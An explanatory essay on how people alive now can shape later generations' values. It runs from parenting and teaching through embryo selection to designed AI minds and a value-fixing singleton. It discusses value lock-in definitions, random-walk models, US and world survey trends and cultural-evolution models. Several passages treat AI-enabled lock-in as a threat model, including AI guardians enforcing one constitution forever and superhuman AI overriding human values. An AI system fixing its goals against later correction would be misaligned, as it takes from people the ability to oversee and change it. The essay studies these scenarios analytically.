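# How the current generation can influence the values of future generations, from parenting to permanent lock-in

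## What does it mean to influence the values of later generations?

Each generation shapes what later ones care about. Parents raise children, schools teach them, laws and markets reward some kinds of conduct more than others, and people with many children leave more descendants who resemble them. Most of this influence is unplanned. Economists, psychologists and geneticists have long studied parts of the process. More recently, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether new technology could give people alive now much more control over it, whether through genes, artificial minds with chosen goals, or a single world power that keeps one set of values in force permanently.

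A couple might want their great-grandchildren to care about the suffering of animals. Those great-grandchildren will be born about sixty years after the couple's own children, and each will have six other great-grandparents. The couple can set an example at home, choose a school and join a community of like-minded people. They may one day be able to choose an embryo for its temperament, or commission an AI tutor that outlasts them. A world government that happened to agree with them could impose the value on everybody. How much would each of these affect whether their great-grandchildren care about animal suffering?

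### Values, influence and control

A value, in the sense that matters to this couple, is something a person cares about for its own sake and acts to bring about. It differs from a factual belief, such as that fish feel pain, and from an opinion that changes with the news. A great-grandchild who gives up meat because it has become expensive does not hold the couple's value, while one who eats only meat from well-treated animals may well hold it. Values are therefore hard to measure, because researchers mostly see survey answers and behaviour.

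The couple influence their great-grandchildren's values if those values would have been different had the couple acted differently, whether or not the couple intended it. For example, moving to another city for work can change whom their children befriend and marry, and so what their great-grandchildren care about. Control is influence that reliably produces the values the couple were aiming at.

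Let V(a) be the values the great-grandchildren would hold if the couple took action a. The couple have influence if V(a) and V(b) differ for some pair of actions open to them. They have control over a target value t only if they can identify an action a for which V(a) is close to t and stays close across the circumstances the great-grandchildren might plausibly meet. Influence and control both come in degrees.

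Suppose the father strictly forbids meat. He searches school bags for ham sandwiches and lectures dinner guests, and his children come to hate the subject and raise their own children to eat meat. Under a milder father, they would have grown up fairly sympathetic to animals, like their neighbours. He has had a large influence that has already lasted two generations, but he has no control over it. This is partly because he lacks knowledge, since a father who could foresee the rebellion would have been less strict. Or suppose that society comes to care about animals without the couple's influence. Their great-grandchildren then agree with them completely, but the couple did nothing to bring this about.

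### Five steps

The table sets out the means of influence in five steps, from unplanned family habits to a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

| Step | Exists today? | Who chooses | How faithful the copying is | How many people it reaches | How long the effect lasts | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned family and group transmission | Yes | Nobody; selection and circumstance do most of the sorting | Low for one family, higher for what a whole group shares | Everyone | A few generations for one family; small traces of some group differences for centuries | Peers, marriage, migration, new ways of making a living |
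| Deliberate teaching | Yes | Parents, schools, religious bodies, states | Low to moderate; labels copy better than commitment | One household up to a country's children | Up to a lifetime; longer if each generation teaches the next | Rebellion, rival teachers, a new government |
| Genetic selection and enhancement | Embryo selection, yes; choosing moral dispositions, hypothetical | Parents and clinics, perhaps states | Shifts dispositions; cannot write in a particular moral belief | Children of the people who use it, and their descendants | A lifetime in each person; weaker with each outside partner | Mixing with other genes, upbringing, later editing |
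| Designed minds | AI systems with trained-in goals, yes; minds that keep a goal indefinitely, hypothetical | Developers and whoever directs them | Near-perfect from copy to copy; uncertain when developers first instil the value | As many copies as the hardware can run, and the people who deal with them | Until replacement; possibly without limit | Retraining, replacement, change as the mind learns, competition |
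| A singleton that fixes values | Hypothetical | Whoever holds power at the top | Potentially very high, with constant checking and correction | Everyone under its rule | Possibly as long as usable resources last | A change of heart at the top, failure from within, a stronger alien civilisation |

If the couple make no special effort, their children will still pick up a good deal from them, along with much else, in a mix that nobody controls. Aeon's *What passes from one generation to the next is not only genetic* says core values still pass from old to young within the family, but in competition with the influence of peers, social media and the events that shape each cohort as it comes of age. In their own account of how parents pass on preferences, the economists Bisin and Verdier (2001) noted that most earlier analyses had relied on evolutionary selection. On that view, the couple's concern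 for animals spreads if the people who hold it have more children or attract more imitators, and declines if they don't, whatever the couple wanted.

A couple's influence on their descendants' values is also diluted with each generation. The couple are two of a great-grandchild's eight great-grandparents, so if all eight counted equally, they would have a quarter of the influence. Marriage within a like-minded community slows the dilution, because the other six then hold similar values.

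Measurements over longer periods suggest modest effects. *Can we influence the values of our descendants?*, a review commissioned by the Forethought Foundation, covers seven papers on very old influences, such as whether people whose ancestors lived where slavers raided are less trusting today. The reviewer was sceptical at first but came to believe in small effects, of about 0.1 standard deviations in the outcome for each standard deviation of exposure. The reviewer inferred, as a rule of thumb, that at most a tenth of a deliberate cultural change would persist in future generations. That inference is loose. The papers mostly concern ancestors much further back than great-grandparents, so the couple might do better than a tenth. The papers also compare one population with another, so they would not detect an influence that reached every population equally.

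Deliberate teaching lets the couple choose which value to pass on and how, but their descendants may pick up the wrong part of it. In discussion of the same review, the reviewer cited twin research, summarised by the economist Bryan Caplan, which found that parents strongly affect which religion their children profess but have surprisingly little effect on how devout they become. If concern for animals works the same way, the couple could end up with great-grandchildren who call themselves vegetarians out of family loyalty and give animals little thought. To reach those great-grandchildren, the teaching also has to succeed in three successive generations, and the couple teach only the first.

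Influencing descendants through genes would not require each generation to repeat the effort, but it would be less precise than upbringing. Companies already sell embryo selection, which ranks embryos partly by polygenic scores, predictions that add up the small effects of many genetic variants. No such score specifically predicts concern for animals. At best, the couple might one day select for a general disposition such as empathy and rely on upbringing to direct it towards animals. Their great-grandchildren would still get, on average, only a quarter of their DNA from the couple. Even if all parents could choose children who matched them exactly, the population's values would still change, because some parents would have more children than others.

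The copying problem nearly disappears with designed minds. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that software for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could outlast any particular machine because people can copy it with high fidelity. An AI tutor that cared about animals could teach children exactly as it had taught their grandparents. But developers can only imperfectly train AI systems towards chosen values today, and copying would preserve any mistakes. A system that keeps learning may also change. Even if the tutor's values stay the same, the children can rebel against them, as they might against a father's.

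A singleton could remove most of the obstacles that limit other ways of influencing later generations' values. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, asks why past emperors and dictators failed to keep their societies as they were. He lists ageing and death, the turnover of generations, rulers' limited ability to monitor their subjects, natural disasters, the wish for improvement, and attack from outside. He thinks advanced technology could weaken nearly all of these, and that outside attack is the most likely to remain, but a singleton by definition has no rival on Earth. A generation can therefore have enormous control over the future even if nearly all of its members have none. The couple would get great-grandchildren who care about animals if the people or machines in charge had that goal too. Otherwise, their great-grandchildren might have the opposite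 values, and the couple could do nothing about it.

### Combinations, and what "stronger" means

People can use several of these means at once, and already do. In Noema's *Optimized Offspring*, Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture and genes evolve together, says that people have always shaped the gene pool slowly and indirectly, because cultural preferences affect whom they choose as mates. If parents teach a child to admire kindness, and the child later marries a kind person for that reason, their teaching has slightly influenced which genes are passed on. States could combine teaching and genetic selection more directly. In an exchange about designer babies on Econlib, an economics site, one writer feared that if political disposition turned out to have some genetic basis, governments would get involved in designing babies as they once got involved in schooling. The other thought this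 was possible but was not worried, and expected parents to select for sympathy if anything, since kindness is among the main things they try to teach. A singleton would presumably run schools and build AI systems as well as hold power.

The steps also don't have to arrive in the order of the table. Developers train AI systems towards chosen values now, while selecting embryos for a moral disposition remains hypothetical, so part of the fourth step has come before the part of the third that would matter most to the couple. The ambition to fix a society's values is older than either. *What is lock-in*, a working paper from the group Formation Research, separates cases in which humans act alone from those in which they use AI and those in which AI leads, and offers the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini as the best past examples of the first. Under all three, people attempted something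 like the last step with little more than schools, propaganda and police, though Hitler's regime lasted only twelve years and Mussolini's about two decades.

Calling one means of influence "stronger" than another can also mislead, because strength could refer to precision, reach or duration, and a means can have one without the others. A household AI with exactly the couple's attitude to animals would be precise, but it would reach only one family and might last only until the next upgrade. The medieval Catholic Church may be the opposite case. The Forethought Foundation's review finds a strong case for cultural transmission in work by Schulz and colleagues, who report that places where the Church established itself earlier are more individualistic today. The cause is uncertain, though it probably has to do with religion and family structure. If the Church did cause this, its influence was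 vast and lasted for centuries, but it is hard to believe that medieval bishops were aiming at modern individualism.

Sixty years is a long time for the couple, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill is interested in effects on a much longer timescale. These effects could easily not have happened, are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole future, and change how good that future is. A value that survives to the couple's great-grandchildren and then fades would hardly count as lasting by that standard.

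### Where the range comes from

In a guest post for Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, the philosopher Regina Rini (2015) describes the near end of the range. She begins by noting that moral attitudes change. Temperance, for example, was a moral crusade in America a century earlier but has left hardly a trace. Every generation, she writes, has some control over its children's attitudes through parenting and school, and new methods are widening that control. One is designing institutions so that the easy or default choice is also the socially valuable one. Another is gene editing, which she expects to reach generations far beyond people's own children. She thinks editing might alter how receptive the brain is to chemicals that affect a person's readiness to trust, or their preference for their own ethnic group, though it could not program a moral belief. She compares this to a thumb on the scale, which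 in the terms used above means influence with partial control.

Defaults fit the five steps only loosely. A canteen that serves vegetables unless a diner asks for meat changes what people eat from the first day, but it may not change what they care about. If it does, it works much like teaching.

One reader asked Rini which actions leave a thumbprint on later generations' values, and whether teaching moral philosophy counts. She replied that teaching does affect the future course of morality, but that its effects are comparatively small, or at least already accepted, and that she suspected the new technologies would be more effective. The reader doubted this, arguing that universal education, universal suffrage and telecommunications had already transformed how people form and pass on their ethics, and that people who can engineer themselves can also reverse the engineering. Neither had measurements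 to support their view. The point about reversal is weaker than it looks, because a change in values can also change whether anyone wants to reverse it. Rini herself worried about producing generations less willing to question harmful norms, and such people would be slow to seek a reversal.

Permanent lock-in is the most extreme case. In *Value lock-in notes*, the physicist Jess Riedel (2021) reviewed the arguments for and against the claim that, if stable, goal-directed AGI exists, it will be technologically feasible for such an agent to fix its goals permanently. *What is lock-in* attributes to him a definition under which an AGI singleton has locked in its values if they do not change over time, and the lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth. In a broader sense, which requires neither AGI nor a singleton, lock-in is any event after which the range of likely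 long-run outcomes for some feature of the world is much smaller than before. Karnofsky describes the notes as informal work from Riedel's time at the funder Open Philanthropy, and takes from them the idea of digital error correction, which means keeping several copies of anything important and using them to reverse any changes. Karnofsky calls his own treatment of the subject under-developed.

Riedel's unfinished report for Open Philanthropy became part of a longer study, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). The study argues that lock-in is feasible, but the three say explicitly that they do not take the future to depend heavily on choices made now. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could not later change, and perhaps most people would reach similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough. Then the couple's great-grandchildren,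 or some much later descendants, might come to care about animals whatever anyone does today.

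## Why is slow change in values not the same as lock-in?

The speed at which values change does not show how many long-run outcomes remain likely. Suppose the couple look through a century of surveys and find that concern for animals has barely moved. This would not show that their society's values are locked in, because slow change can still lead to many different outcomes. If concern had doubled instead, the society could still be moving quickly towards the only outcome left.

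### Definitions of lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's long-term future, the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". *AGI and lock-in* rejects this definition because, although it fits ordinary usage, it leaves open who would be making the change. For example, a ruler might build AI guardians that want to keep a ban on meat in force for ever. The people living under the ban would find it almost impossible to change, while the guardians could easily lift it but never will, because they don't want to.

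Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this problem by counting likely outcomes. Their broader definition, given earlier, says that a lock-in event greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. For values, they add a narrower term, global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might come to hold many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This lock-in doesn't have to be permanent, but it must last for millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is.

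The three define lock-in by the uncertainty of an imagined, hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. No such observer exists, so the definition is easier to understand than to apply. An ordinary person's uncertainty would not work, because the couple could become surer about the future by reading a good book on politics without anything in the world becoming locked in. The three also concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess from the settled views of a society that has thought for a long time and would still be willing to change its mind.

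In an interview, Finnveden gave a simpler definition: a property is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Other writers count anything that stays the same for a long time, within reasonable error bounds. By that definition, the Great Wall of China is locked in, even though some of its bricks have moved. This makes lock-in easier to measure, but it also makes it easy to repeat the couple's mistake. A custom that has lasted two thousand years might end next year, and its age alone does not show that the alternatives have become unlikely.

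A definition of lock-in based on stability can also miss societies locked into a course that keeps changing. MacAskill's Forethought essay gives the example of an endless cycle of boom and bust. In another of his examples, either the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligent AI is invented. The winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but which country won could still affect how good the long-run future is. He also rejects defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape, because that would exclude what he regards as central cases, in which people in power could reshape society but keep choosing not to.

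MacAskill thinks the definition in *AGI and lock-in* is the best available, and he concludes from it that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence. An outcome is path dependent if it could easily have been different had history gone another way. There is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker path dependence, because nobody can say exactly how far uncertainty has to fall. The couple's question is therefore one of degree rather than yes or no.

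### Speed, uncertainty and dependence

Three quantities need separate names. The rate of value change is how far values move per year or generation. Long-run uncertainty is how widely the likely outcomes are spread. Dependence on present choices is how much of that spread people alive now could affect by acting differently.

Bits are a convenient unit for uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If eight value systems are equally likely to prevail in the long run, it takes three tosses to pick one, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. An event that leaves only two of them, equally likely, brings it down to 1 bit, a loss of 2 bits. When the probabilities p are unequal, the formula is

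H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The measure does not depend on speed. The 2 bits might be lost in an afternoon through a coup, or over ten thousand years, and values might be changing quickly or slowly in either case. Bits can also be lost without any outcome becoming impossible. If one system has a 93% chance and the other seven have 1% each, H is about 0.6 bits, so the world has lost 2.4 bits while all eight systems remain possible. The measure is crude because it treats two mild variants of vegetarianism as being as different as kindness and cruelty.

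We can also use bits to measure how much the long run depends on a choice. Suppose the current generation is equally likely to choose either of two constitutions, and each would leave a different four of the eight systems equally likely. Learning the choice would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the long run from 3 bits to 2, so the dependence is 1 bit. If both constitutions would instead leave the same four systems equally likely, the uncertainty would be 2 bits with or without knowing the choice, so the dependence would be zero even if people disagreed strongly about which to choose.

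*AGI and lock-in* begins with five claims about what will happen to intelligent life, and they come apart along these lines.

| Claim | What happens | Is the long run uncertain today? | Does it depend on choices made now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Humanity almost certainly goes extinct within a million years | Hardly | Hardly |
| B | Life spreads to the stars and competition rapidly drives it towards maximal reproduction | Hardly | Hardly |
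| C | Moral reflection reliably leads to one "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures | Hardly | Hardly |
| D | Nobody can ever predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next 1,000 years | Yes, and it stays that way | Perhaps, but nobody could foresee how |
| E | Intelligent beings can stabilise society for millions or trillions of years, in many different forms | Yes, though perhaps not for much longer | It depends on early events, which may or may not include today's choices |

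Under claims A, B and C, the outcome is settled, but not by anyone alive today. Under C, for example, the couple's descendants might come to care about animals whatever anyone does now. Under B, they will care only if caring helps them reproduce. The study argues for E as a claim about what is feasible. It considers D unlikely, but accepts that someone could reasonably argue that the world will probably end up as A, B or C describes.

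Even if E is true, a later generation might do the settling. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability of entering one within n years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for a thousand years and more than 99.99% for ten thousand, but only about 6% for the sixty years that matter to the couple.

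The yearly chance of entering a stable state might also fall. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the chance of ever entering one would be less than 20%. The three partly answer this by arguing that if many stable states that once seemed fairly likely became permanently very unlikely, something about the society must already have stabilised. That may be true, but the stabilised feature might not be anything the couple care about.

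### Slow and open, fast and locked

Let V be a society's average concern for animals, measured in standard deviations of concern among people today. Suppose it moves each generation by a random step that is as likely to be up as down, with a typical size of 0.01. Because the steps partly cancel out, the typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of generations n:

typical displacement = 0.01 × √n.

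After three generations, the change is less than 0.02 standard deviations, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. After a million generations, it is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 standard deviations. If concern follows a bell curve, about 95% of people today are within 2 standard deviations of the average, so the average person then would have an attitude to animals that virtually nobody has now. That person might be far more compassionate or far more callous, so the long-run direction of values is not settled even though they hardly change in anyone's lifetime.

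A million generations is a very long time, about thirty million years. After one million years, the typical displacement would be 1.8 standard deviations.

Another society might follow a fixed timetable of reforms, banning cages in year 10, slaughterhouses in year 30 and pet shops in year 60. Its schools would prepare each generation for the next step so reliably that average concern for animals would rise by exactly 0.5 standard deviations per generation. In four generations it would move further than the drifting society typically moves in a million years. But anyone who knew the timetable could have predicted every change, so there would have been 0 bits of uncertainty about them from the start.

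| | Long run open | Long run locked |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow change** | A society whose values drift by tiny random steps | An empire whose AI guardians enforce the same constitution for ever |
| **Fast change** | A country where rival movements win over each new generation and any of them might prevail | A society that follows a fixed timetable of reforms, or repeats the same cycle of boom and bust |

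Whether an action now still matters later depends on the persistence coefficient r, the share of a difference in values that remains one generation later. If r stays constant, the share remaining after t generations is rᵗ. The couple's dilution among other ancestors corresponds to an r of 0.5, because their great-grandchildren come two generations after their children, and 0.5² leaves a quarter of the difference. With an r of 0.9, half of a difference disappears in about 7 generations. With 0.99 it takes 69 generations, or roughly two thousand years, and with 0.999 it takes about 690. An influence can therefore last for millions of years only if r is extremely close to 1.

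A high r gives the couple lasting influence but may give them very little control. In the drifting society, nothing pulls values back, so r is 1. If the couple somehow raised the whole society's concern by 0.1 standard deviations, every later generation would be 0.1 higher than otherwise. But after a million generations, random steps of the same kind would have moved the average by about 10 standard deviations, up or down. The chance that the society ends up more concerned than it began would be 50.4%, compared with 50% without the couple's effort.

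Real societies won't have a constant r. An invasion can end a stable tradition in a year, and people in power can make their position more secure over time. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to last 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then 40, and so on, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten stages would cover 10,230 years. If each stage had a 95% chance of success, the government would have about a 60% chance of surviving all ten, and it would eventually fall. But if the risk of failure started at 5% and halved at each stage, it would have about a 90% chance of never falling.

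Lock-in can also be slow. *AGI and lock-in* describes a group that first makes society stable in other ways and becomes surer of its values only over hundreds of years of reflection. There might be no particular date when those values became locked in.

### How fast do values change now?

Values in real societies can change quickly, at least on some questions. In 1996, 27% of Americans thought same-sex marriage should be legal. By 2022, 71% did, an average rise of 1.7 percentage points a year. If attitudes follow a bell curve and people say yes above a fixed threshold, the average attitude shifted by about 1.2 standard deviations in those 26 years. The drifting society described above would typically need about 14,000 generations to move as far.

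Support for same-sex marriage has since stopped rising. Gallup found 65% support in 2026, down six points from the peak in 2022 and 2023. It also found that only 38% considered changing one's gender morally acceptable, down eight points from 2021. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, describe an overall flattening with a continuing decline among Republicans. Gallup had earlier reported that 55% of Republicans supported same-sex marriage in 2021 and 2022, before their support fell back below half.

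Opinions have also shifted on older and less contested matters. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026) reports that 83% of Americans consider birth control morally acceptable, down from 92% in 2022. The figure for having a baby outside marriage fell from 70% to 58%. Opinions about particular acts like these can change while values stay the same.

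Over longer periods, Americans' answers to the General Social Survey, which began in 1972, have mostly become more liberal. Davis (2011), in *A Generation of Attitude Trends Among U.S. Householders*, compared 43 attitudes between the early 1970s and 2006–2008. He attributed the liberal shift to rising education and to younger people replacing older ones, and thought that events affecting all ages had pushed attitudes mildly in a conservative direction. He also argued that the long-term cause of liberal change was slowly weakening.

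Values have not changed in the same direction in every country. The World Values Survey covered roughly 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. From the first round to the last, the spread between countries' average views on whether homosexuality is justifiable grew by 141%. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Most of the widening came in the first five of the seven rounds, and it then levelled off.

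### Changing minds or changing people?

A society's average values can change because people change their minds, or because people with different values replace those who die. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement. Kiley and Vaisey tested for it in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), using 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same people three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

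Their test compares two models of a person's answer y at time t:

active updating: y(t) = y(t − 1) + new influences

settled dispositions: y(t) = fixed baseline + temporary influences

Suppose people answer the same question three times. If they update their views, each change carries over, so the third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If they have a fixed baseline, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of updating, and most of the rest showed only weak signs, though questions about gay rights showed stronger ones. Many apparent changes of mind are passing moods or careless answers.

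*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) repeated the exercise with a different statistical method. It treated each question in each group of respondents as a separate case, 536 in all. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every group: reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun result is reassuring about the method, because a gun stays in the home until someone gets rid of it, so changes in that answer should last. However, the method cannot show what proportion of people made lasting changes, and the data cover only four years.

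People may also update less on topics they avoid discussing. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, studied 56 World Values Survey questions in eight countries. They predicted opinions from year of birth alone, then let each birth cohort's average shift over time and checked how much the prediction improved. The prediction improved less for sensitive topics, which suggests that more of the change on those topics came from younger cohorts replacing older ones.

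Cohort replacement, in which new adults take the place of those who die, can change public opinion only so fast. If adult life lasts about sixty years, roughly 1.7% of adults are replaced each year. Suppose 80% of new adults support same-sex marriage, compared with 30% of the adults who die. Replacement would then raise support by about 0.8 percentage points a year. Support actually rose about twice as fast, so many adults must have changed their minds.

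The recent fall is even harder to explain by replacement. If every American who died had been a supporter and every new adult an opponent, support would have fallen by only 5 points in three years, but it fell by 6. Sampling error could explain part of that drop, but replacement can't explain much of it. Replacement also doesn't explain most of the change on many other questions. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change* used General Social Survey data from 1972 to 1996 and found that demographic trends explained about a third of the change in a typical attitude.

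### Why surveys cannot show whether the long run is open

The drifting society has an r of 1. Another society could take the same random steps but have an r of 0.999, so that a slight pull towards a fixed point removes a thousandth of any departure each generation. Forty years of data cover less than two generations, and no survey could tell these societies apart even after two. In the long run, the first society's typical displacement grows without limit, while the second typically stays within about 0.2 standard deviations of its fixed point.

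A steady trend is no better as evidence of lock-in. In 2022, someone extending the same-sex marriage figures in a straight line would have predicted 78% support in 2026, 13 points too high. The later decline doesn't show that the long-run outcome is still open either, because a society locked into a cycle would also have reversals. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly but always ends up in a single slot. Measuring how fast values change, like timing the ball, wouldn't reveal whether the outcome was fixed in advance.

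Surveys also record only the history that happened, so they cannot show how much depends on present choices, though comparing countries helps a little. The growing gap between Australia and Pakistan is evidence against the idea that modern life quickly brings everyone to the same values, but it is consistent with claim C if convergence takes a thousand years of reflection. The same survey found that countries with similar incomes have held similar values over the past forty years. Wealth may largely determine values, whatever anybody chooses, or choices made long ago may have affected both.

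### Does AI do more than speed up the drift?

If values have always drifted, advanced AI might only make them drift faster. Hanson (2012) argued that human values changed faster whenever human capacities grew faster, as in the transitions to farming and industry. As change speeds up and lives get no shorter, each person sees more of it, and older people increasingly share the world with younger, more powerful people whose values they dislike. Hanson was commenting on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and he saw their fear of superior machines as an example of this.

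According to Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson later asked the AI researcher Katja Grace whether the worry is about how fast values will change or about what kind of change AI will bring. Hanson thinks the difference in kind is smaller than people believe. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responded to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He objected that their reasoning applies to any descendants whom selection or training has changed. He thinks human culture is already very flexible and would change values fairly quickly without AI. He also doubts that clock time matters, as opposed to how much happens to the creatures living through it.

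Hanson concedes that the speed of change matters to people who discount the future at a moderate rate. Suppose a certain amount of drift in values would take 1,000 years without AI and 10 years with it. The speed makes little difference to someone who cares equally about all future times, because nearly all of the future comes after the drift either way. It also makes little difference to someone who cares only about next year, because most of the drift comes later in both cases. But someone who discounts the future by 1% a year gives the world after the drift almost no weight if the drift takes 1,000 years, and about 90% of full weight if it takes 10.

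The random walk supports part of Hanson's argument. A million steps produce a typical displacement of 10 standard deviations whether they take 30 million years or 30 years. If AI only made the steps come faster, the range of eventual outcomes would stay the same. His point about clock time is less convincing for biological humans, who would have less time to react to each step because their thinking would not speed up with the world.

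If Hanson's view is right, making AI systems do what their developers intend may not be enough to solve the problem. One comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, Grace's account of their conversation, points out that values would still drift if AI systems were only as well aligned as humans are. Stopping the drift would take better alignment than that, and Hanson worries that stopping it might lead to a civilisation too cautious to settle other stars within the next billion years.

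Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, agrees that people have never controlled where their values were going. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, he writes that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common and hierarchies stricter. He thinks that as long as competition is strong or random drift is substantial, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". He allows exceptions, such as the early Christians, who had a fairly lasting influence. He objects to describing the danger of AI as humanity "losing control" of the future, because he thinks humanity never had that control.

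But Garfinkel disagrees with Hanson about whether AI is special. Human biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values, he argues, and AI systems need not share those biases. In terms of the random walk, AI could make the steps larger or remove a pull towards the centre, which would widen the range of outcomes as well as bring them sooner. Garfinkel thinks the result could be much worse by present standards than the agricultural revolution was by the standards of hunter-gatherers. He treats whether people will have less freedom to choose the result as a separate question. A hunter-gatherer who could not prevent farming and a modern person who cannot prevent an AI-run world may be equally powerless over the long run, even if one outcome is far worse.

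Other participants replied that people may never have controlled the future but might soon become able to, and that badly designed AI could permanently end that chance. Garfinkel himself had listed this kind of missed opportunity among the clearer ways to state the worry. He noted that politics could make humanity miss the opportunity even if every AI system worked as intended, much as politics defeated the Baruch Plan to put nuclear weapons under international control.

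Another participant asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology. "Certainly not arbitrarily far", Garfinkel answered, adding that technology had changed the world much more than random drift had. Someone then pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even compared with southern China, where the climate and crops are more like India's. Garfinkel accepted that such differences can be important and lasting. But he guessed that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it actually did. He thinks that, to a significant degree, farming came first and approval of hierarchy and slavery followed.

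## How did values pass down when nobody planned the outcome?

Garfinkel thinks that farming came first and approval of hierarchy and slavery followed. If so, generations of farmers picked up values that their foraging ancestors lacked, and hardly anyone can have planned the change. Researchers in cultural evolution study how such changes happen, using mathematical models adapted from genetics. The field's two foundational books are by Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985).

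### Variation, learning and spread

In these models, customs can spread without anyone considering the long-term future. The models start with variation. In an imaginary village, some households keep an old ox until it dies and others slaughter it, and children learn one custom or the other from the people around them. One custom then spreads at the other's expense, perhaps because the households that follow it have more children, or because learners find it more appealing. *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel* (Mesoudi, 2017) adds migration and chance as causes. Newcomers may bring a custom with them, and in a small village the only three households that spare their oxen may all happen to be childless.

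Children can learn a custom from their parents (vertical transmission), from other members of the older generation, such as teachers and aunts (oblique transmission), or from peers (horizontal transmission). Values can therefore spread faster than human genes, which pass only from parent to child and so spread no faster than their carriers reproduce. One teacher can pass a value to a thousand pupils, and pupils can spread it through a school in a term.

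An early study of the Aka, a foraging people in central Africa, asked them who had taught them various things. They named their parents for most of what they knew, including hunting, infant care and norms of sharing, but not for singing and dancing. People misremember who taught them what, so later researchers instead asked whom people would go to for advice, or measured how closely different people's knowledge matched. Mesoudi concludes from this work that people learn first from their parents and then update what they know from other adults and peers, usually the most skilled ones. Much of this evidence concerns practical skills, and he warns that the pattern may vary from one domain to another. The values people learn from their parents might therefore last longer than the skills they learn from them, or less long.

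People also have rules of thumb about whom to copy. Suppose 70% of people eat with chopsticks. Someone who copies a person picked at random has a 70% chance of using chopsticks too. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* reserves the term conformist bias for a chance higher than that. A simple way to get one is to look at three random people and do what most of them do. If a share p of the village spares its oxen, the share in the next generation is then

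p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The custom spreads from 70% of the village to 78%, 88%, 96% and then more than 99% in four generations. In a neighbouring village where only 30% spare their oxen, it disappears just as fast. Conformist copying therefore makes each village more uniform while keeping the villages different from each other, which might partly explain why vegetarianism has stayed so much more common in India than in China. It works against the couple, whose concern for animals is a minority view. The evidence that people copy this way is mixed, though. According to Mesoudi, the classic psychology experiments on conformity cannot distinguish conformist copying from ordinary social influence, and many participants in newer experiments make too little use of what others could teach them.

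Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people of high standing. Learners can see who is successful more easily than they can work out why, so they may copy all of a successful person's habits, including useless ones. In Fiji, Joseph Henrich and James Broesch found that people also sought fishing advice from neighbours they thought were good at growing yams. If people who admire a neighbour's farming also take that neighbour's advice on fishing, they may also copy how the neighbour treats animals. One respected farmer could then change a village's values without meaning to.

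### Why Italian families shrank

Italian women began having fewer children in the nineteenth century, and the average eventually fell from about five to about two. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman asked why. Natural selection is a poor explanation. Parents sometimes end up with more grandchildren by raising fewer, stronger children, but Italian mothers could surely have raised more than two healthy children.

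If daughters had simply copied their mothers, small families would have died out. Suppose half of all women have two children and the other half have five. The women with small families then have only two of every seven children, so their share falls from 50% to 29% in one generation, 14% in the next and 6% in the third. For the average family size to fall, daughters had to learn from someone other than their mothers.

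Even when some daughters copy women other than their mothers, small families will not spread if those daughters choose whom to copy at random. Suppose 10% of women have small families, half of all daughters copy their mothers, and the other half copy a random woman of their mothers' generation. The share with small families still falls to about 7%. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman concluded that women must have been disposed to have small families while these were still rare around them. Prestige might explain this, if others looked up to the first women who had small families.

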